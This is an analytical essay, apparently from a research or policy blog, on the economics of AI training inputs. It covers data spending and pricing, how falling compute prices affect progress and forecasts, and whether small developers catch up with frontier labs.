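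Cheap environments are also hard to check. The AutoEnv project reports that model-written environments cost about $4 each on average, according to *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026). That is a five-thousandth of the price of a website copy, though the products differ. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to make buggy website copies that are useless for training.

Distillation also requires a stronger model that has already been trained. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't provide better abilities at 10^25 FLOP. A frontier developer can still distil its own unreleased models, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

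### Does better data explain the gains in efficiency?

Epoch AI thinks better data probably accounts for most of the measured gains in training efficiency. Its article draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Developers also spend heavily on data, which they would be unlikely to do if it helped little. Models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more plausible explanation for this than methods whose gains depend on larger training runs.

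The experiments by Patel and Han described earlier support this argument, though less strongly than their title implies. The gains from newer data and newer recipes overlapped, so the share due to data depends on which is changed first. Data accounts for about 92% of the combined 15-fold gain on a logarithmic scale if it changes first, and about 52% if the recipe does. The 12-fold gain from data over six years also averages only about 1.5-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold.

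Distillation could explain part of that gap, because the usual estimates include the student's compute but not the teacher's. Epoch AI has doubts about this, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. In Ho and colleagues' model, most of the gain came from more efficient use of data, but small changes in how they fitted the model sometimes reversed the result. Better data is probably the largest single cause of recent gains, though nobody has shown this for frontier training runs. For developers who copy stronger models, it may explain most of the gains.

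If this is true, estimates of falling training costs count the FLOP a run needs but omit what the developer spent on data to reduce that compute. Suppose better data cuts the compute for the $19 million run by two-thirds, saving nearly $13 million. If the data cost $10 million, the developer saves less than $3 million on its first run. It gets the full saving only on later runs that reuse the data, as does anyone else who gets the data free.

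### What developers spend on data

Investors and industry insiders estimate that AI developers' spending on training data exceeded $10 billion in 2025, most of it by about five companies, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article from The Verge. There are no good statistics, according to the same article. Epoch AI's breakdowns of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai don't list data separately.

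The training data market has grown quickly, judging by sellers' revenues. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. Its rival Handshake passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, and Micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

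Developers still spend much more on compute than on data. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the year from September 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025. That is nearly twice the estimate for the whole industry's data spending.

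ddkang's claim that human data costs more than compute is compatible with these figures because it concerns "marginal" compute, which is much less than a developer's whole computing bill. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, expects data budgets to grow until they rival compute budgets, at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would take a more than tenfold increase from 2025.

### Which data prices are falling?

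The evidence of falling prices is strongest for synthetic text, because its price follows the price of inference. Filtering web text gets cheaper for the same reason. Ready-made datasets probably cost each buyer less than custom work, since the seller can spread the cost over several customers. Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made datasets, so competition could push their price down further.

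Expert work and the hardest practice tasks are probably becoming more expensive, but the evidence is limited to advertised rates and a change in what developers ask for. For licensed text, the only price evidence comes from isolated deals. Revenue at data companies is growing, but this could come from higher prices or from larger orders. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues knew of no compilation that tracked data efficiency over time, and there still seems to be no public record of how the price of a fixed kind of data has changed.

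A useful series would measure how much a dollar of data improves a model. Developers can test this by training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers have begun doing this to check whether the data they buy is worth the price, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

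## Do cheaper inputs speed up AI progress?

Cheaper compute speeds up AI progress, but developers' growing budgets have contributed more. By the usual accounting, about a quarter of the growth in the compute behind frontier models comes from falling chip prices, and the rest comes from rising spending. The true share from falling prices is probably higher, because lower prices encourage developers to spend more and let researchers test more ideas. Nobody can do the same calculation for data, because it has no common unit or price series.

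### Dividing the growth between spending and price

The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the FLOP each dollar buys, so the two growth rates multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives each factor a share:

**price's share = ln(growth in FLOP per dollar) / ln(growth in compute)**

Epoch AI tentatively estimated that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. If compute grew 4.5 times a year and FLOP per dollar grew 1.49 times a year, the trend in chip purchases from 2023 to 2025, then spending must have grown about 3 times a year. On a log scale, falling prices would account for 27% of the growth in compute (0.40/1.50), or 20% to 34% across the 90% interval for the price trend. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to spending.

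| What grew | Compute, growth per year | Spending, growth per year | Price's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, illustrative | 4.5 | 3.0 | 27% |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5 | 3.4 | 25% |
| Anthropic, all compute | 6.0 (implied) | 4 | 22% |
| OpenAI, all compute | 4.5 (implied) | 3 | 27% |
| All AI chips sold since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.7 (implied) | 44% |

The spending figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026 and cover all the companies' uses of compute, including serving customers. The implied growth in compute assumes that each company's compute per dollar rose as fast as the average chip buyer's, which slightly overstates OpenAI's gains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s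 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, which is growth of just over 4 times a year. If spending tripled each year, OpenAI got about 37% more compute per dollar annually, and price's share of the growth in compute falls to 22%.

Price matters more for the market as a whole because the average buyer's budget has grown more slowly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

The split also changes a great deal from year to year. In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, quarterly spending rose sevenfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, while performance per dollar rose only 6%, so price contributed about 3% of the growth in computing power sold. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, spending rose 56% and performance per dollar about 80%, so price contributed 57%. The share of "about a quarter" is an average over a period that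 includes both.

Compute is only one source of progress. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade of improvement in language models to increases in scale. If falling prices accounted for 27% of the growth in scale, they directly accounted for about 18% of the improvement.

### Would developers have spent as much at higher prices?

This accounting assumes that spending would have grown just as fast if prices had stayed flat. Whether that is true depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then:

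- compute bought is proportional to price^(−ε)
- spending is proportional to price^(1 − ε)

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on compute and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys 1.4 times as much compute and its bill falls to $71 million. With an elasticity of 1, it still spends $100 million and gets twice the compute. With an elasticity of 2, it buys four times as much and spends $200 million. The elasticity also determines how much of the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute to attribute to falling prices.

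| Elasticity | Compute after price halves | Spending after price halves | Price's share of 4.5-fold growth | Yearly growth had prices stayed flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 13% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 time | 27% | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 53% | 2.0 times |

The usual split is therefore correct only if the elasticity is 1. If it were 2, falling prices would explain more than half of the growth, because they would also have caused part of the rise in spending.

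Dividing the growth in compute by the fall in price, both in logs, gives an elasticity of 3.8. That is much too high, because demand also rose for reasons unrelated to price. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. A company whose sales grow that fast would buy more chips even if prices stayed the same. Chip spending also rose sevenfold in 2023 and early 2024, when performance per dollar barely moved, so that rise must have had some other cause. Even that episode doesn't give a clean estimate, because Nvidia's supply limited how many chips buyers could get.

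The price elasticity of demand for compute probably varies between buyers. A university group with a fixed grant has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it spends the whole grant at any price. A firm that uses AI to sort its invoices has an elasticity close to zero, because it has a fixed number of invoices. A frontier developer's elasticity can be well above 1 if cheaper compute makes a larger model worth training and investors agree to pay for it.

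### Epoch AI's case that efficiency raises spending

When DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models drew wide attention in early 2025, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. V3 had matched or beaten Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI replied that such efficiency gains would instead increase spending on compute, both in real dollars and as a share of GDP.

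In this argument, a better algorithm counts as a cut in the price of AI. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, which measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, AI's share of total spending grows as its price falls, and if it is below 1, the share shrinks. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity works much like the price elasticity in the table.

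Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a value above 1. One is the performance effect, which makes very large training runs a better investment. The other is that AI may replace human labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when the article appeared. If AI could do everything workers do, businesses would have reason to spend up to a hundred times as much on computing as they did then.

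Epoch AI acknowledges evidence against its article's conclusion. Supporters of that conclusion often cite the Jevons paradox, but most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, with only part of the saving lost to extra demand. Better fuel economy in cars, for example, mostly lowers fuel bills. Computing is also an awkward precedent. Its inflation-adjusted cost fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 but then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Similarly, a second phone is of little use to someone who can only use one at a time. Epoch AI accepts that if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, efficiency would eventually lower spending on it.

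So the argument depends on AI continuing to find new uses, especially in work that people now do. It also applies more to some kinds of efficiency than to others. Epoch AI expected V3's design changes to help at the largest scales too, whereas distillation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper and gives a frontier developer less reason to enlarge its next training run.

Epoch AI's historical evidence is weaker than the article suggests. Compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, which disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. But the trend alone can't show whether efficiency gains drove that rise or whether spending rose for other reasons despite them.

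The prediction has been right so far. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or 3% of US GDP. That is well above computing's 1% share in 2000, although the 2026 figure includes buildings and spending outside the United States.

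Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May and that this had stimulated AI use and demand for compute, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. That suggests high elasticity, though after a 60% price cut, total spending rises only if customers use more than 2.5 times as many tokens. They may have done so, but Nvidia has a financial interest in this account, and part of the fall in average token prices came from customers switching to cheaper models.

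### Cheap compute and the discovery of better methods

Growth accounting usually treats hardware and algorithms as separate sources of progress, but they are connected because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AI developers often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, though the company doesn't say how much of that went to experiments.

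At the rental price used earlier, a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a $1 million research budget pays for 5,000 small training runs of 10^20 FLOP each. If a dollar bought only a seventeenth as much, roughly the difference in computation per dollar between Nvidia's leading chips of 2016 and 2022, the same budget would pay for about 290. A team with 290 runs has to choose its ideas carefully, so it may miss good ones that look unpromising until someone has tried many versions of them.

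The debate over how much this matters goes back to experiments comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same performance. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and found that the amount had fallen 44-fold in about seven years. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 blog post, used this and later estimates to argue that better methods had become a bigger source of progress than larger training runs.

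One commenter on the post objected that such comparisons attribute the whole gain to better ideas, because they measure how much faster the final version of a method is but omit the computing used to find it. The commenter claimed that most of the methods would never have appeared if FLOP per dollar had stayed constant. In the commenter's view, researchers short of compute would have spent their time on hand-made tweaks with no lasting value. They could not have run the trial and error that published papers leave out, and a good idea tested only at a tiny scale would have convinced nobody. The commenter asked readers to imagine that computers had stopped improving in 2011, when a top graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, and to consider whether researchers would still have arrived at GPT-4, only later. Another commenter recalled that DeepMind tried something like 17 configurations of its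 Go-playing program AlphaGo before one worked, and doubted that the team would have persisted at twice the price.

The thought experiment is persuasive about the extreme case of twelve years without any better hardware, but it is weaker evidence about a modest change in price, such as a few years in which FLOP per dollar grows by 20% a year instead of 49%.

There is also evidence that some important methods need little compute to discover. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that research on algorithms needs many small runs more than one enormous run. For example, in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP, which cost a fraction of a cent today. The Chinchilla rule is a counterexample. It has no clear advantage over the older rule at 10^20 FLOP, so someone had to pay for larger runs to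 see the difference. Commenters disagreed about whether the Chinchilla rule was a discovery or just the result of having enough compute to try an obvious idea.

The history in the blog post is also evidence against a close link between algorithmic progress and growth in the largest training runs. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in these runs was doubling every 3.4 months. A later study put the doubling time at about 10 months, yet estimates of algorithmic progress rose over the same period, from a doubling every 16 months to one every 9 months. If the two were closely linked, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But the estimates have wide error bars, and the compute available for ordinary experiments kept growing.

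Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated how easily research compute and researchers' labour replace each other. A simple version of the kind of formula they fitted, with equal weights, is:

**research output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

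K is research compute, L is labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes, and a team with little compute can make up for it with more people. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds back the other. Starting from K = L = 1 and leaving the number of researchers unchanged, the formula gives:

| | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with a tenth of the compute |
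|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 0.43 |

If compute and labour are complements, cheaper compute speeds up progress only up to a point unless developers also hire more people, while a shortage of compute slows progress severely. If they are substitutes, extra compute helps more, and a shortage is less harmful.

Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second version that accounts for the size of the leading models. The second version reflects the idea that researchers learn most from experiments near the scale of the models they hope to improve. As frontier models grow, each such experiment costs more, so a larger compute budget does not necessarily pay for more of them. The data cover four companies over eleven years and can't show which version is right.

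More recent theoretical work treats the question as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models experimental compute as a separate input whose scarcity could slow algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits experimental compute from its model but warns that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

It is plausible that most methods discovered over decades would have gone undiscovered without falling prices, but this is unproven for periods of a few years. The contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible gives some idea of what researchers can do when the scale of each run stays fixed. Efficiency in the contest improved about 1.6-fold a year, well below most estimates for the whole field. Progress would probably have been even slower if prices had really stayed fixed, because the contestants had modern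 chips and could borrow ideas from richer laboratories.

### What forecasts assume about prices

Many forecasts of advanced AI project trends in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, and the forecast date is the year when effective compute passes an estimated requirement.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known example. TAI is transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it by analogy with biology, for example from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Her median estimate for when TAI would arrive was about 2050.

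| Input | Cotra's central assumption | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years (32% a year) | up 37–49% a year |
| Compute needed for a fixed ability | halves every 2–3 years | falls perhaps 3- to 10-fold a year |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years | up 3- to 3.5-fold a year |

Cotra's assumption about chip prices has held up best. It was slightly pessimistic, whereas Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress and the growth of spending. If Cotra's date was too late, the chip price assumption is only a small part of the reason.

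Yet the forecast depends heavily on prices continuing to fall. Between 2025 and 2050, Cotra's trends give about ten doublings of effective compute from cheaper hardware, ten from better algorithms and a little over eight from spending, whose growth slows once a training run costs 1% of US GDP. If FLOP per dollar had stopped improving in 2025, algorithms would have to make up nearly all of the missing ten doublings at one every 2.5 years, which would move the date from 2050 to the early 2070s. This rough calculation uses the central trends and ignores the wide spread in Cotra's estimates of the requirement.

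Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model uses the same approach with faster trends. It uses a scaling law to estimate how much training an AI model needs before expert judges can't easily tell its scientific writing from a human's. Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146% to 246% a year, or about 3-fold at the midpoint. Algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year before adjustments. The median date is 2029, though Epoch AI presented the result as an extrapolation of trends, not its overall view.

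In the model, a dollar is assumed to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023 and more each year after that, in line with the speed of the best chips plus an allowance for designs specialised for AI. How accurate this has been depends on whether the chips are rented or bought. In October 2026, a dollar of H100 rent bought about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, barely more than the assumed figure for 2023. Someone who bought the same chip for $26,000 and ran it for six years would get nearly 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity and buildings.

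Epoch AI's trends can be used to estimate the effect of frozen prices, a case it didn't publish. If spending grows 3-fold, algorithms 2.5-fold and FLOP per dollar 1.49-fold a year, holding FLOP per dollar constant makes any milestone take about 20% longer. The median forecast moves from 2029 to 2030, seven years after 2023 instead of six. The shift is much smaller than in Cotra's forecast because the other two trends are faster and have less time to run into limits. Later dates in the forecast would move further because the model caps spending at a small share of world output. Once a developer reaches the cap, only falling prices and better algorithms can add much effective compute.

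In the model itself, an end to hardware progress would have the odd effect of quadrupling the FLOP a buyer gets from each chip, because the model assumes that owners keep chips for three years if hardware improves by 30% a year and for 12 years if it doesn't improve at all. Chips do stay useful for longer when nothing better replaces them, but a developer can't train an AI model today with computation that a chip will do ten years from now.

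Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) treats FLOP per dollar as a result of investment rather than a fixed trend. In its model, companies fund hardware research, which makes chips better value with diminishing returns, and AI gradually takes over more of the research. Recent price data can't confirm or refute a single assumed rate of improvement, because the rate depends on how much everyone invests. A freeze in prices would slow the growth of training runs. It would also make AI workers more expensive and so slow the research they do, an effect that a simple extrapolation would miss.

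A more recent model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explicitly assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. The paper concludes that the growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The model has no separate assumption about price, but its conclusion can be applied to a change in price. If prices stopped falling and spending kept growing 3-fold a year, compute would grow 3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. On a log scale, that is 73% of the old growth rate, so a milestone five years away would take nearly seven. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's model comes from assuming that slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of methods.

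All these estimates assume that spending grows at the same rate whatever happens to prices. If the elasticity of demand is above 1, a freeze in prices would slow spending growth too, and the delays would be longer.

### Rapid progress while rents rose

AI progress stayed rapid in 2026 even though chip rents rose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in September, and by mid-November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored higher. This doesn't show that the price of compute hardly matters.

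In the short run, the supply of compute seems to limit the richest developers more than its price does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes how Anthropic ran out of capacity and bought $5 billion worth of short-term compute, at prices significantly above those in its long-term agreements. It could afford those prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If its whole compute bill had been 35% higher, matching the rise in H100 rents from January to October, it would still have earned $1.54 per dollar of compute. The company told investors that it consistently had less compute than its customers wanted.

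But 2026 is a poor test of what higher prices do. Rents rose because demand rose, so price and quantity went up together. That pattern shows how slowly supply responds, but it shows little about how much more compute developers would have bought at lower prices. Developers also didn't pay 2026 rents for most of the compute behind that year's models. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so any effect of the 2026 prices on its research should appear mainly in models from 2027 and 2028. Nvidia reported in November that some customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew multi-year contracts for its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

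Price will matter more as budgets approach their limits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Since then Anthropic has disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and data centres, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion falls due within a year, but the company is relying on revenue it has yet to earn.

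The supply of AI chips also limits growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs estimates that the two held 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they would hold about 80% within five years if their compute quadrupled annually while the world's tripled. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total production.

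Suppose worldwide investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and the industry wants to keep quadrupling its compute every year. If FLOP per dollar rises 49% a year, investment would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. With no improvement in price, it would have to reach $16 trillion. Neither sum looks feasible unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If investment levelled off instead, all further growth in the compute bought each year would come from falling prices. A tenfold increase would then take nearly six years, compared with about 18 months when compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

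## Do falling costs help small developers catch up with large ones?

Falling costs help small developers reach abilities that large ones already have, but don't close the gap on their own, because the same savings help large developers build better models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were roughly three to nine months behind the best closed ones. Their developers had much smaller budgets and would probably have been further behind with cheaper inputs alone, but they could also learn from the leaders' models and methods.

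### Who gains when data and compute go further

Tucker and colleagues described the access and performance effects for data before anyone applied them to compute. In their model, a better method changes performance with *d* examples from f(d) to f(a × d). This lets a firm with little data match a data-rich rival's old results, but it also lets the rival improve on them.

Other methods work more like giving everyone a fixed amount of extra data, c, so that performance becomes f(d + c). In transfer learning, for example, a model trains on a large general dataset before a small specialised one. Such methods favour small firms much more. Suppose a small firm has 1 million examples, a large firm has 100 million, and the error rate is proportional to d^−0.35.

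| | Small firm's error rate | Large firm's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10% | 2.0% |
| Both firms gain 10 million examples | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Every example is worth ten | 4.5% | 0.9% |

The extra examples more than halve the small firm's error rate and hardly change the large firm's. If each example instead becomes as useful as ten, both error rates fall by 55%. The gap between them shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3.6, but the large firm still makes only a fifth as many errors as the small one.

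Cheaper chips and better algorithms mostly multiply what a budget can buy, so they help large developers too. Pilz and colleagues give an example of how much falling costs can widen access. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford it, but the leading developers had moved on to harder problems.

### One ability, three budgets

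Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with fixed budgets, each hoping to train a model with a new "Capability X". The large one is trying to advance the frontier, the medium-sized one wants AI for its products, and the small one is an individual or a research group. Suppose their budgets are $1 billion, $50 million and $100,000, and that training a model with X would cost $2 billion today. Suppose too that this cost falls 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example that combined better methods with cheaper compute.

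| Year | Cost of X | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | no | no | no |
| 1 | $440 million | yes | no | no |
| 3 | $22 million | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | $54,000 | yes | yes | yes |

By the third year, when the medium-sized developer reaches X, the large developer's $1 billion buys what would have cost $91 billion at the start. By then, the large developer probably has abilities that nobody had when X first appeared.

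The delay between two developers depends on the ratio of their budgets and on how fast the cost falls:

**delay in years = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(yearly fall in cost)**

If a small developer has one-twentieth of a large developer's budget, it lags by 2.0 years when the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, and by 1.3 years when it falls tenfold. Faster progress shortens the delay, but the large developer can still afford 20 times as much compute at any given moment.

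### What widens or narrows the gap

Small developers catch up completely when better performance stops being useful. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer gives anyone much advantage at that task. This can also happen well before performance is perfect. For example, an app that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

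Further improvement can be valuable even when a system already scores high. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks, on average, before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. That difference can matter to a company that wants to leave the system unsupervised.

Some products, such as self-driving cars, have no market until performance passes a threshold. If an efficiency gain takes only one or two companies past the threshold, they have the whole market until a later gain lets others in. Cheaper inputs can therefore increase market concentration for a while.

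Large companies can also earn more from the same improvement. If better recommendations make people spend 5% more time in an app, the gain is far greater for a company with a billion users than for one with a million. Established companies can put a new model into products that people already use, as Google did when it built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers may then stay even after a rival's model becomes as good.

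A slight advantage can also be enough to win everything. In high-speed trading, a tiny edge can decide who makes the profit, and in a lawsuit only one side can win. Efficiency gains that reach everyone equally don't change who is first, so the leader keeps winning.

So far the market for language models looks less winner-take-all than this. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and many businesses choose a cheaper one. But OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the shift, because most Claude users, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

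When large developers' budgets grow, smaller developers take longer to catch up. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In the three-developer example, a later ability would cost $2 trillion at today's efficiency. With fixed budgets, the medium-sized developer reaches it two years after the large one. If the large developer's budget triples every year, the delay is about four years.

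Secrecy can also widen the gap between large and small developers. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that new methods were spreading mainly when employees changed companies. A method that stays inside one company improves that company's models without lowering the cost for others to reach a given level of performance.

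### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will nearly catch up even if large ones keep increasing their budgets exponentially. They compare a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer that always spends the same amount, $1,000 in their main example. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. The avoidable part of a model's loss is proportional to C^−α, where C is effective compute, so the gap after *t* years is:

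**loss gap = A × (C₀ × s^t)^−α − A × (C₀ × s^t × b^t)^−α**

Here A is a constant, C₀ is the compute both developers start with, *s* is their shared yearly growth and *b* is the extra growth from the leader's rising budget. Suppose α is 0.154, *s* is 4.5 and *b* is 3, and both start with an avoidable loss of 1.

| Years | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
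| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

After ten years the leader is spending 59,000 times as much as the meek developer, but both have so little avoidable loss left that the gap is small. The gap is widest at:

**t = ln(ln(s × b) / ln(s)) / (α × ln(b))**

In this example, the gap is widest a little over three years after the meek developer's budget was last enough to match the leaders. A budget of $1,000 was last enough around 2017, so by this reasoning someone with $1,000 is already past the widest point.

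The timing depends heavily on the exponent α. With α at 0.057, from an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years. The result also assumes that everyone gets the new methods. If secrecy cut the meek developer's growth from 4.5-fold to 3-fold a year while the leader's stayed the same, the gap after ten years would be 0.17 instead of 0.08. The gap would still shrink eventually, as long as some progress reached everyone.

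The assumption that the leader's budget keeps tripling every year is weaker, though dropping it strengthens the case for convergence. A developer that spent $100 million on a run and tripled its budget every year would be spending $5.9 trillion after ten years. If its budget stopped growing after five years, the gap at ten years would be about 0.06.

It's harder to say what a loss gap of 0.08 means in practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The answer is about 2.65 tokens divided by the loss gap. That gives 13 tokens after three years and 33 after ten, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a couple of sentences would still be enough.

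People who only use models may catch up much faster than people who train them. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model ten times as large, which would normally have taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues assume that inference prices fall ninefold a year and find that the gap for users closes much sooner. In data from Artificial Analysis, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were converging with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. They also compared small and large models, using size as a rough proxy for training budget, but the results were inconclusive and suggested a constant or widening gap.

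The argument works best for models that imitate human text, because there is a limit to how well anything can predict that text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, since these models can acquire skills that are rare or absent in human text. They also doubt that it applies to direct competition, where an opponent can look for the few situations that a slightly weaker model handles badly.

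### Bounded and unbounded measures

The same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether small developers catch up depends on how one measures ability. If a measure rises with compute but has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam, small and large developers approach the same limit and the gap closes.

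On a measure that has no limit and grows smoothly with compute C, the two developers' scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. After *t* years the meek developer's compute has grown by s^t and the leader's by (s × b)^t. The logarithms of these are t × ln(s) and t × ln(s × b), so the gap on a logarithmic scale grows every year. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant gap of ln(2.60/1.50), or 0.55, with the numbers used above. Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising from about 4.1 to 4.7 when compute increases from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

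The same models from the earlier example can illustrate both outcomes, depending on how we measure performance. Suppose we replace avoidable loss with the natural logarithm of 1/(avoidable loss), which rises by the same amount every time the avoidable loss halves. The gap between the developers is then α × t × ln(b), which grows by about 0.17 a year for as long as the leader's budget keeps growing. It reaches 0.51 after three years and 1.69 after ten. At that point, the meek developer's avoidable loss is only 0.08 higher than the leader's, but 5.4 times as large.

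The logarithm of 1/loss matters because a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its avoidable loss when errors are rare. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The meek model will eventually be good enough for someone who only needs 99% accuracy, but someone who values every further tenfold cut in errors will always prefer the leader's model.

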